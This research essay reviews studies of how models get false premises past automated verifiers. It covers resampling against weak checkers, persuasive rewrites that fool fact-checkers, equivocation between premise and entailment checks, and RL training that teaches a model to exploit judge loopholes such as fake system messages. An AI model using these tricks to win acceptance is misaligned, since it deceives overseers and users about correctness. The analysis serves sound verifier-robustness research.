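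Since the verifier had matched the final answer, most of these solutions presumably got it right but had unsound or incomplete reasoning, which is a milder error than a false premise. Retrying a problem also differs from rewording a premise, because a new attempt can be correct where the last one was wrong, while a false premise stays false in every wording. The inference from repeated rejection works in both cases.

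Another of their tests is closer to pure selection. Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the problems, so a solution ending in 0 would pass whether or not it was correct. Llama 3.1 8B matched the planted answer in 4.3% of samples with two attempts and 28.1% with sixteen. A rate of 4.3% in two attempts corresponds to 2.2% per attempt, and the selection formula then gives about 30% for sixteen. Sampling more and keeping whatever passed was enough to find the errors in the answer key, even though the model had no instruction to look for them.

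### Resampling against an imperfect verifier

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that a weak model can't always match a strong one by generating answers until one passes a verifier, if the verifier sometimes passes wrong answers. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. If 30% of a model's attempts at a task are right and another 10% are wrong but pass, then on average 75% of its accepted answers are right, however many attempts it makes.

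Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two sets of short programming tasks. The verifier was each benchmark's own unit tests, which are automatic checks that run the program on example inputs. A much larger hidden set of tests served as a proxy for correctness. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

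The share of false positives among passing programs also rose with the number of attempts. Each attempt at a task had the same chances as the last, but models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs made up more of what passed. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models. When they counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

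Proof checkers are an exception, because the only downside of resampling against one is the time it takes. The same would be true of a premise check that never accepted a false premise.

In these experiments the models were trying to solve the task, and the false positives were a side effect. A prover that only needs its answer accepted gains as much from a false positive as from a correct answer. It has no reason to stop at five attempts, because the harm that makes further attempts unwise falls on whoever relies on the result.

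Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, report that sampling more solutions does not eliminate flawed ones in mathematics either. Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer, was the most affected measure. A second model is also an unreliable filter for the solutions a search finds. GPT-4o did poorly at spotting the flawed solutions that human annotators had identified. Rao and colleagues found a similar problem in their hardest group, where mathematicians found fault with 49% of the passing solutions, while two model judges found fault with only 24% and 13%.

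### Fifteen rewrites of each claim

Unlike these studies, *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) varies the wording of a fixed claim. It reports both the average and the worst case, which are needed to test the formula. The researchers told a language model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite each claim in 23 styles of persuasive rhetoric without changing the facts. After manually checking whether the rewrites kept their truth labels, they dropped eight styles and kept 15.

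The claims come from two public collections based on Wikipedia. FEVER claims are about eight tokens long, while FEVEROUS claims are about 25, and some of the FEVEROUS evidence comes from tables and lists. The main verifier was RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that the team trained to label claims true or false. It was given only the claim in one condition and the claim with the correct evidence in the other, as if a perfect search engine had found that evidence.

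Leite and colleagues simulated two attackers. The first submits a random rewrite, so its success rate is the average over all the rewrites. The second can query the verifier and submits the rewrite most likely to get the wrong verdict. On a false claim, it succeeds if at least one of the 15 rewrites passes, and the selection formula estimates the probability of this. The next table compares the success rates on false claims with the formula's prediction.

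| Claims and condition | Average rewrite | Prediction for 15 rewrites | Worst of 15 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim only | 30.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| FEVER, with evidence | 7.0% | 66% | 75.9% |
| FEVEROUS, claim only | 31.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| FEVEROUS, with evidence | 3.9% | 45% | 43.4% |

The first and last columns are far apart in every row, whereas they would be equal if all the errors had fallen on the same claims. In the claim-only condition, RoBERTa accepted at least one version of almost every false claim it had rejected. Its errors were spread over the claims rather than concentrated on a few facts that it had wrong.

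These percentages cover only claims that the verifier judged correctly in their original wording. They exclude the false claims it accepted from the start, which an attacker could use without any search. Because the comparison starts from zero acceptances, any rewording that affects the verdicts at all will produce some. The 30.6% is therefore not the verifier's overall false-acceptance rate on persuasive text.

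The close match doesn't prove that the errors are independent, because two departures from independence have opposite effects. If some claims are harder to get accepted than others, the worst-of-15 figure falls below the prediction, as in the earlier table. If some styles work better than others, the figure rises above the prediction. For example, if one style never works and another works 40% of the time, the average is 20% and the formula predicts that 36% of claims will pass in at least one style, but the true figure is 40%.

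With evidence supplied, the styles' success rates on FEVER ranged from 1% to 38%. Multiplying the 15 separate failure rates predicts that at least one style would succeed on 74% of claims, much closer to the observed 75.9% than the 66% predicted from the average rate. The same calculation for FEVEROUS gives 57%, well above the observed 43.4%, so there were probably some claims on which no style worked. Both calculations are rough, since the rates reported for the separate styles average slightly higher than the overall rates in the table.

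Supplying the evidence cut the attacker's average success rate to less than a quarter on FEVER and to about an eighth on FEVEROUS. But a 7% error rate is still high against an attacker with 15 tries, and the search reversed most of the reduction on FEVER.

The evidence condition is also a best case for the verifier, because a real fact-checking system has to find the evidence first, usually with the claim itself as the search query. Leite and colleagues tested this step separately. On FEVER, an average rewrite lowered the share of the right Wikipedia pages that appeared in the top five results by 17 percentage points for a keyword search and 8 points for a search based on learned representations of meaning. When the attacker chose the worst rewrite for each claim, neither search returned more than 9% of the right pages. How much this helps a prover depends on what the system does when the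 search fails. A system that rejects any premise without support, as NELLIE does, would reject the reworded premise, while one that falls back on the model's own knowledge would again be checking the claim alone.

### Language models as verifiers

RoBERTa is a much simpler model than the ones that check premises in systems like Entailer. Leite and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two larger language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which they also trained on the fact-checking data. For these they report overall accuracy:

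| Verifier and condition | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Average persuasive rewrite | Worst of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER, claim only | 82.8% | 77.7% | 62.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER, with evidence | 90.3% | 86.7% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVEROUS, claim only | 61.7% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVEROUS, with evidence | 85.0% | 83.8% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER, claim only | 84.4% | 80.1% | 68.4% | 3.8% |
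| Mistral 7B, FEVER, with evidence | 91.4% | 87.6% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVEROUS, claim only | 64.5% | 63.3% | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVEROUS, with evidence | 88.6% | 88.1% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Accuracy also falls when the verifier rejects true claims, and when evidence was supplied, the rewrites got true claims rejected more often than they got false ones accepted. For RoBERTa on FEVER, the average rewrite changed 39% of correct "true" verdicts to "false" and 7% of correct "false" verdicts to "true". The worst rewrite changed every correct "true" verdict to "false".

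The accuracy figures still give a lower limit on false acceptance. Half of the FEVER test claims are false, and Llama's accuracy is 12.7%. Even if all its correct verdicts were on false claims, Llama would have judged only 25.4% of those claims correctly. So at least 74% of the false claims had a rewrite that Llama accepted when given the evidence. The same reasoning gives at least 70% for Mistral. On FEVEROUS with evidence, the limits are about 24% for Llama and 54% for Mistral. These percentages include false claims that the models had already accepted in the original wording.

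Training on the fact-checking data might have made the verifiers fragile, since a model that sees only claims can learn to recognise the style of the false ones in its training set. To test this, the team also ran Llama 3 8B without this training and asked it to answer true or false. This zero-shot verifier, which works from instructions alone, is the experiment's closest match to a premise check. On FEVER without evidence, its accuracy was 75.3% on the original claims, 59.9% on the average rewrite and 18.2% on the worst. With evidence, the figures were 89.3%, 77.1% and 15.3%.

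In the claim-only condition, the untrained model's accuracy was 18.2%, while the trained model's fell to 1.0%. This fits the suspicion that part of the collapse came from habits learned on the benchmark. But 18.2% is still very low, and it implies that at least 63% of the false claims had an accepted rewrite.

Neutral paraphrasing reduced accuracy much less. For these two models, accuracy fell by about four or five points on FEVER and at most about one point on FEVEROUS, where Llama's claim-only accuracy even rose slightly. This agrees with the studies that found verdicts mostly stable under ordinary rewording. These changes should be compared with the effect of the average persuasive rewrite rather than the worst of 15, because each claim had only one neutral paraphrase. If the verifier accepted 5% of the neutral paraphrases of each false claim, trying 15 random ones would find an accepted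 wording for 54% of the claims. Leite and colleagues did not search over neutral paraphrases, so their results don't show how much of the worst-case drop in accuracy requires rhetoric and how much selection alone would produce.

### Small verifiers and doubtful labels

The largest language model that Leite and colleagues tested as a verifier has 8 billion parameters. They chose small open models so that others could repeat the work and because larger ones needed more computing power than they had. A frontier model has learned far more of the facts in these claims and would probably have a lower p on most of them. If p fell to 0.001, 15 independent tries would have only a 1.5% chance of at least one acceptance, though 700 tries would still have about a 50% chance.

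The claim-only results on FEVEROUS deserve little weight because the verifiers could hardly tell true claims from false ones before the attack, so they had little accuracy to lose. On the original claims, the three trained verifiers scored between 62% and 65% and the untrained Llama scored 55%, while always answering "true" would have scored 53%. The FEVER results are better evidence because the trained models started with accuracies above 80%.

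Changing the rewriting model, however, made little difference. When Llama 3 8B wrote the FEVEROUS rewrites instead of Qwen2.5-7B, RoBERTa's average accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the earlier results in both conditions. The team repeated only the random attacker with Llama, so the comparison doesn't cover the worst-of-15 figures.

A more serious difficulty is that a rewrite may not keep the original claim's truth label. In the manual check, an annotator judged 30 rewrites in each style against the evidence, without seeing the original claim. Among the 15 styles that the team kept, 90.2% of the rewrites had the same label as the original, 1.6% had the opposite label and 8.2% had become impossible to verify. These error rates are low for a randomly chosen rewrite, but they matter more when an attacker picks the worst of 15, because the selection formula applies to faulty rewrites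 as well. If errors are independent, a 9.8% rate of lost labels means that 79% of claims have at least one such rewrite among their 15, and a 1.6% rate of flipped labels means that 21% have at least one with the opposite label.

The experiment counts an attack as successful even when the verifier accepts a rewrite that has become true or unverifiable. Accepting a true rewrite is not a mistake, and accepting an unverifiable one may be only a small mistake. With evidence supplied, the average success rate on FEVER was 7.0%. That is less than the 9.8% of rewrites whose original label no longer applied, so these faulty rewrites could in principle account for a large part of the successes. They can't explain most of the 30.6% success rate without evidence.

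Searching for wordings that the verifier accepts also picks up claims whose original labels were wrong. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack is the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. FEVER labels this claim false, but the evidence printed beside it describes the album that way, so the verifier was correcting an error when it switched to "true".

Even the 90.2% covers only the truth label. Leite and colleagues deliberately did not require a rewrite to keep the exact meaning of the original, and two different false claims carry the same label. So some accepted rewrites may be false premises with a different meaning from the original, and a prover would still have to show that its conclusion follows from them.

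## When a reworded premise no longer says the same thing

When a prover rewords "copper is magnetic" until the verifier answers "true", the accepted sentence may no longer make the original claim. The verifier can come to accept a rewording in three ways, only one of which is a plain mistake about copper.

A reworded premise may still mean the same thing as the original. "Copper is one of the metals that magnets attract" is as false as "copper is magnetic", so a verifier that accepts the reworded version is wrong.

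Rewording can also turn a false premise into a weaker one that is true. "Copper responds to magnetic fields" is true because a magnet repels copper, though far too weakly to feel. The premise check should pass this sentence, but the entailment check should then reject the argument, because repulsion gives no reason to think that a magnet attracts a penny.

A reworded premise may also have two readings. "Copper reacts to magnets" is true if any effect counts as a reaction, but false if it means that magnets pull copper the way they pull iron. The premise check may accept the sentence on the true reading while the argument depends on the false one.

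### Why both checks can pass a bad argument

A false conclusion passes only if both checks accept the same text. But the same text can be interpreted differently in each check, which makes this requirement weaker than it looks. In the invented scores below, "a penny is made of copper" again gets 0.99.

| How the checks read "copper reacts to magnets" | Premise score | Entailment score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
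| Both read it as "magnets affect copper somehow" | 0.90 | 0.10 | Rejected |
| Both read it as "magnets attract copper" | 0.20 | 0.95 | Rejected |
| Premise check: "affect somehow"; entailment check: "attract" | 0.90 | 0.95 | Accepted, product 0.85 |

The product of 0.85 beats the 0.75 that the true argument scored in the earlier example. Neither check has misjudged the reading it used.

In Entailer, the sentence could easily have one meaning in the premise check and another in the entailment check, because the two checks have different inputs. The premise check can score the sentence alone, while the entailment check also gets "a magnet attracts a penny", which makes attraction the natural reading. Tafjord and colleagues also trained the model to take the question and proposed answer as extra input to the premise check, but this input is optional.

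Logicians call this trick equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an argument that death is happiness, because the end of life is death and happiness is the end of life. "End" means finish in one premise and purpose in the other. The ambiguous phrase has to occur twice in this textbook form, but one occurrence is enough when the verifier runs separate checks, because it reads the phrase twice and can interpret it differently each time.

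In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis examined what happens to logic when people accept premises that are only "true on some disambiguation", meaning true on at least one reading. In the argument "A or B; not A; therefore B", someone might accept "A or B" because A is true in one sense, accept "not A" because A is false in another, and so conclude B even though B is plainly false. Classical validity prevents this only if each ambiguous word keeps the same reading throughout the argument.

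For a premise p, with r and r′ standing for readings, separate scoring establishes at best

there is an r on which p is true, and there is an r′ on which p supports the conclusion

but a sound argument needs r and r′ to be the same. One way to guarantee this is for the premise check to demand truth on every reading. The other is for the entailment check to demand support on every reading. Either would stop "copper reacts to magnets". Lewis also points out that nobody has to remove all ambiguity. For simple logic, it is enough to reword each sentence until it is true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them.

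A verifier would first have to notice that a sentence has several readings. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tested this with altered versions of ambiguous sentences. Most language models struggled to identify the ambiguity, and some tended to answer "yes" regardless of the sentence. Linear probes on the models' activations detected the ambiguity reliably, though probes have trouble with unfamiliar wording.

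Claimify, a system that extracts checkable claims from text, looks for ambiguity before any claim is checked. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes how a language model flags unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and sentences whose grammar allows two interpretations, then decides whether the context resolves the ambiguity. In "Copper reacts to magnets", the ambiguity is in the word "reacts", so the sentence has neither problem. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists several reasons people disagree when they label entailments, including words with several senses, things a sentence implies without stating, and inferences that are only probable. A prover therefore has many places to look for a second reading.

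Human judges have trouble with this too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which two people debated physics puzzles before a judge, one of them arguing for a wrong answer. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, which made it hard to refer to anything precisely, and the dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever helped defend the part under challenge. To address this, the team let the honest debater question copies of the opponent, which couldn't communicate with one another, and show the judge any inconsistent answers. In an ordinary premise check, there is no opponent to ask what "reacts" means.

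### Counting only the rewrites that keep the false claim

Many attack experiments count any rewrite that changes the verifier's verdict as a success, which mixes all three cases. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the rewrites that still make the original false claim from those that don't.

They took 400 false claims from FEVER, along with the Wikipedia evidence that refutes them. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, rewrote each claim in five ways:

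- **Colloquial:** put the claim in casual or different words.
- **Complex:** add further propositions, time relations or ambiguous names.
- **Fact mixing:** blend in people, relations or facts from other contexts.
- **Omission:** remove or weaken important details.
- **Addition:** keep the claim and add a plausible detail that the evidence doesn't support.

Cen and colleagues collected 4,000 rewrites. Each rewriting model received the evidence but never the verifier's verdict, and it made only one attempt per claim and method, so it could not search for wording that the verifier would accept. The verifiers were versions of Gemma-7B and the older, much smaller BERT, both trained on FEVER. Each verifier was tested only on claims it had correctly rejected in their original wording, which left 375 for Gemma and 331 for BERT.

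To decide whether a rewrite keeps the claim, AtomEval splits the original into atoms. An atom consists of a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as a date, a quantity or a "not". A small entailment model then tests whether the rewrite entails each atom, and fixed rules compare details such as dates and quantities. The rewrite passes this gate only if every original atom is still recoverable. It may add things, because the test runs in one direction. The valid success rate is

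(1/N) × Σ [verdict changed]ᵢ × [claim kept]ᵢ

where N is the number of claims tested and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds for claim i and 0 otherwise. Dropping the second bracket gives the usual attack success rate. The table gives both, as percentages:

| Method | Rewriter | Gemma, all successes | Gemma, claim kept | BERT, all successes | BERT, claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial | GPT-4.1 | 17.07 | 2.40 | 12.69 | 10.27 |
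| Colloquial | Mistral-7B | 40.53 | 4.80 | 25.68 | 9.67 |
| Complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.00 | 7.47 | 57.10 | 51.66 |
| Complex | Mistral-7B | 68.27 | 8.80 | 90.03 | 15.11 |
| Fact mixing | GPT-4.1 | 16.53 | 8.27 | 31.12 | 13.29 |
| Fact mixing | Mistral-7B | 37.07 | 4.27 | 58.61 | 14.20 |
| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 41.07 | 2.13 | 25.08 | 1.51 |
| Omission | Mistral-7B | 78.40 | 0.27 | 49.85 | 0.00 |
| Addition | GPT-4.1 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
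| Addition | Mistral-7B | 41.87 | 6.67 | 38.97 | 12.69 |

Mistral's omission attack on Gemma has the most inflated success rate. It changed the verdict on 294 claims (78.40%), but only one of those rewrites kept the original claim. This comparison is a little unfair, because omission works by removing details and the gate fails any rewrite that has lost one. But the other methods' success counts also fall when only rewrites that pass the gate are counted. Across all ten combinations, 180 of the 1,319 rewrites that changed Gemma's verdict passed the gate, as did 462 of the 1,325 that changed BERT's.

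Most rewrites that failed the gate weakened the claim. Among the 1,139 such rewrites that succeeded against Gemma, AtomEval marked 92% as having lost or loosened a detail and 62% as having drifted towards what the evidence supports, with many getting both labels. Some corrected the error. One original claim was that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. GPT-4.1's omission rewrite called it a television series, the verifier accepted it, and the usual measure counts this as a successful attack.

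Filtering rewrites by sentence similarity doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence with one date changed or one condition missing still looks much like the original. Cen and colleagues tried keeping only rewrites that a standard sentence-similarity model placed close to the original. This lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1's omission attack on Gemma only from 41.07% to 40.27%, while the gate cut it to 2.13%.

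### Where the false claim survived

GPT-4.1's complex rewrites against BERT are the main exception. They changed the verdict on 189 of 331 claims, and 171 of those rewrites kept the original claim, a valid success rate of 51.66%. All of GPT-4.1's successful additions also passed the gate, 11 against Gemma and 37 against BERT.

Across the two verifiers, 49% of the successful rewordings by GPT-4.1, the better writer, preserved the original claim, compared with 14% of Mistral's. Against Gemma, Mistral was far more successful than GPT-4.1 on the usual measure, but the two had similar numbers of successes that preserved the claim, 93 for Mistral and 87 for GPT-4.1.

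Gemma's average valid success rate of about 5% per rewrite would still be useful to a prover that can try several wordings. If the ten rewrites of each claim succeeded independently, about 39% of the claims would have at least one valid success. The table doesn't show how often the successes fall on the same claims, so the actual share could be anywhere from 9% to 48%. For BERT, the share is at least 52%.

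The examples of rewrites labeled valid are not clear-cut. One of GPT-4.1's complex rewrites described *Danger UXB* as a type of desk that shares its name with a well-known television series. The gate counts the desk claim as kept, and in a sense it is. But the rewrite now seems to be about something else with the same name, so evidence about the series can't refute it. This is equivocation on a name, and the complex method explicitly allows ambiguous names. It would be useful to know how many of the 171 valid successes against BERT depend on the same kind of ambiguity.

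In another example, the false claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, though it came out in 2007. GPT-4.1's rewrite attributes the 2010 date to "insider reports", and AtomEval counts this as valid too. Strictly, though, the rewrite could be true even if the date is wrong, because it describes what some reports have indicated. An argument that used it to establish the 2010 date would also need the premise that the reports are right.

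Cen and colleagues also picked 40 successful rewrites that had failed the gate, 20 for each verifier, and had GPT-4.1 restore the original claim with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the gate, but only nine still fooled the verifier, seven for BERT and two for Gemma. So most of these rewrites had fooled the verifier because they changed the claim's meaning.

### How reliable the gate is

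Two experts checked 400 rewrites by hand, 40 for each combination of method and rewriting model. The gate's decisions matched their final labels 87.5% of the time. Of the gate's 400 atom extractions, 376 were judged correct, compared with 260 for GPT-4.1 working from instructions alone.

The gate's errors are mostly rewrites that it passed but the experts considered invalid. The experts judged that 220 of the 400 rewrites had lost the original claim, and the gate passed 40 of those, or 18%. It also passed 94% of the rewrites that the experts considered valid. Overall, the experts agreed with 81% of its passes, so the valid success rates could be too high as well.

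The 18% rate can't apply unchanged to the rewrites that fooled a verifier. If it did, the gate would have wrongly passed about 200 or more of the successes against Gemma, but it passed only 180 in total. The rate must be lower for these rewrites, though how much lower is unclear. For the omission rewrites, the gap is so large that the direction of the result holds regardless.

### What happens to reported attack rates

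An attack rate that counts every changed verdict is best read as an upper limit on how often the verifier accepted the original false claim. There is no standard correction, because the share of successful attacks that kept the claim ranged from none to all, depending on the instruction and on the model that wrote the text. A correction should lower Leite and colleagues' figures less than those for omission, because they instructed their rewriting model to preserve the facts.

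For a prover, though, the valid success rate can also be too low. AtomEval fails any rewrite that weakens the claim, even if the weaker claim is still false. For example, GPT-4.1 turned the desk into "a piece of furniture". That rewrite didn't fool the verifier, but a similar one that did would work as well as the original claim in an argument that *Danger UXB* is something to put in an office.

### What the entailment check has to catch

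If many accepted rewordings are true but weaker, the premise check is more accurate than the attack rates suggest, and more depends on the entailment check. That check must reject the inference from "responds to magnetic fields" to "is attracted by a magnet".

Entailer accepted a step of roughly this kind in an argument that a magnet will stick to a belt buckle. The premises were that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic and that magnets stick to magnetic metals. The first premise rested on two others, that metal is sometimes magnetic and that a belt buckle is made of metal. The conclusion was correct for the buckle, but the same steps also lead from true starting premises to the false conclusion that a magnet will stick to a solid copper penny. Tafjord and colleagues used a loose standard, counting an entailment as valid if "a person would typically infer" it, and people do make inferences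 like this.

AtomEval's gate uses a small entailment model to check whether a rewrite still entails the original claim. It was wrong on 18% of the rewrites that had lost the claim, which gives a rough idea of how often such a model would miss a weakened premise. That rate is not reassuring, although a frontier model would probably do better.

The error rate may also depend on the conclusion. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias", in which a model tends to affirm a conclusion that probably appeared in its training data, regardless of the premise. This bias should help the verifier reject a false conclusion that its training data contradicts, but it helps the prover when the false conclusion resembles statements in that data. For example, some real pennies have steel cores and stick to magnets, so a model may well have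 learned "a magnet attracts a penny" as a fact.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the bias does harm only when the model doesn't already accept the premise as true. If so, the bias would usually be harmless here, because the premise has just passed a check for truth. But the claim is statistical and concerns ordinary pairs of premises and conclusions. A prover would look for the exceptions, where the premise is true but the conclusion is false and the verifier already accepts it as true.

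Newer models may be less prone to this. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that current models excel at judging whether a syllogism is formally valid and do worse at judging whether its conclusion is believable. Earlier experiments reviewed in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* found instead that models chose plausible conclusions as valid whatever the logic. Even if the newer result is the better guide, skill with logical form doesn't help much with the penny argument. A syllogism shows its form through words like "all" and "some", but the weak point of the penny argument is the meaning of "responds to".

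Some evidence suggests that models choose the wrong reading of a sentence when they judge entailment. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on figurative and indirect sentences in Indian languages, where the intended meaning often contradicts the literal one. When the right answer was "contradiction", the models chose "entailment" 53.8% of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1%, because they tended to take the sentence literally. Science premises are rarely figurative, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a prover would succeed with them.

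A formal solver, like those in VeriCoT and LogicTrack, would be stricter. It can't derive "a magnet attracts a penny" from "copper responds to magnetic fields" unless the prover adds the premise that magnets attract whatever responds to magnetic fields. That premise is false, so the premise check has to reject it in every wording the prover can find.

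## How training can teach a prover the wordings a verifier accepts

Training makes a prover more likely to reuse habits of wording that worked on earlier premises, whereas a prover that only searches has to start again with each premise. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, an automatic check scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. A prover can learn wordings this way without any intent to deceive.

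### How acceptance changes what the prover writes

The simplest version of this training is to keep the arguments the verifier accepts and retrain the prover on them, much as Hong and colleagues did with their highest-scoring trees. If the retrained prover reproduces the mix of arguments it learned from, each wording's new frequency is proportional to its old frequency times its acceptance rate.

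Suppose the prover writes "copper is magnetic" 99 times in 100 and an equally false rewording once, and the verifier accepts the original 20% of the time and the rewording 85% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewording by 0.85/0.20, or 4.25. Its share goes from 1% to 4% after one round, 15% after two, 44% after three and 93% after five.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why the training objective can't prevent this. When the verifier gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the quantity that training maximises is

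J = P(correct and accepted) + P(wrong and accepted)

J depends only on the sum of the shares of correct and wrongly accepted outputs, so it can rise while the model becomes less accurate. For example, if correct outputs fall from 60% to 50% and wrongly accepted outputs rise from 5% to 30%, J rises from 0.65 to 0.80.

They also derive when h, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, will grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, meaning the parameter changes that raise each probability fastest. In an idealised version of training with small, noiseless steps and a verifier that accepts every correct output, h grows exactly when

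(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and is proportional to h, so existing errors push towards more errors. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. If it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks even though the verifier is flawed.

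The operator can't tell from the training log whether every accepted output is correct or some are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the log would look the same in both cases, because the verifier's labels would be the same. Telling the cases apart requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted outputs.

### Which flaw a model exploits first

A verifier may have many flaws, and a model in training can be rewarded only for those it happens to hit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this predicts which flaw a model will exploit. They define a pattern's exposure as

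exposure = rate at which the starting model produces the pattern × rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it

Each training step in their experiments used 256 outputs, so multiplying this product by 256 gives the number of times the pattern should be rewarded per step at the start of training. The exposure figures below are given as expected rewards per step.

The model being trained to solve mathematics problems was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The judge, a second language model, compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that some judges mark as correct even though they contain no solution. These include lone symbols, random characters, bare claims that the answer is right, and text made to look like a system message.

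Without fine-tuning, the model almost never produced any of the 14 patterns, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. The researchers trained three versions of the model and rotated these percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each level. This varied how often the model produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

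The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-acceptance rate in six, and the highest production rate in two. In five runs, it had the highest value for neither rate.

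Three of the 36 runs were controls that paired the most vulnerable judge with a model fine-tuned on the same answers without the planted patterns. None of the controls showed exploitation, while all three matching runs with planted patterns did. A flaw in the judge was therefore not enough on its own to produce exploitation, at least within 300 steps.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Each exploited pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then, so patterns that were rewarded more frequently took over sooner. On the fitted curve, exploitation begins at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs.

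A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. A judge fine-tuned to verify answers had an accuracy of 0.979 on the model's normal answers, compared with 0.933 for the original judge. Yet on hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted some of the empty patterns far more often.

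### Predictions recorded before training

A rule that fits 12 past runs might not predict new ones, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In six of them, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was the weaker on one of the two rates. These are the first runs of the three settings:

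| Pattern | Produced | Judge accepts | Exposure | Predicted start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 82 | Step 60 |
| Claim of correctness without working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | – | Never |
| Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 62 | Step 40 |
| Opening words of a solution | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | – | Step 50 |
| Claim of correctness without working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 84 | Step 60 |
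| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | – | Never |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first. It came within the predicted range of steps, but always earlier than the central estimate.

In the other four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as an operator might after discovering an exploit. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the prover would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-acceptance rate alone did so in none. In the two runs where the researchers had blocked the pattern exploited earlier, the prover exploited another instead, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Banning the wording a prover exploits might cause a similarly short delay if the verifier accepts other wordings that the prover already uses.

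This is good evidence for exposure, but the setting is narrow. It involves one small model and 14 known patterns, and the 12 main runs with exploitation share three starting models.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the untrained model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. Among the runs with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

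The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), helps to explain this. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, eight in this case. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

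If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight answers, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

When the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. When it accepts six, each of them gets 0.54. Training therefore reinforces an accepted exploit over four times as strongly when the judge rejects the other seven answers as when it accepts five of them.

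Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns in both groups. Some of the difference might still come from the problems themselves, because the hard and easy sets mixed their sources in different proportions.

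Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the effect, but even without that step, an accepted answer would have had an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and between 0.33 and 0.39 on easy ones.

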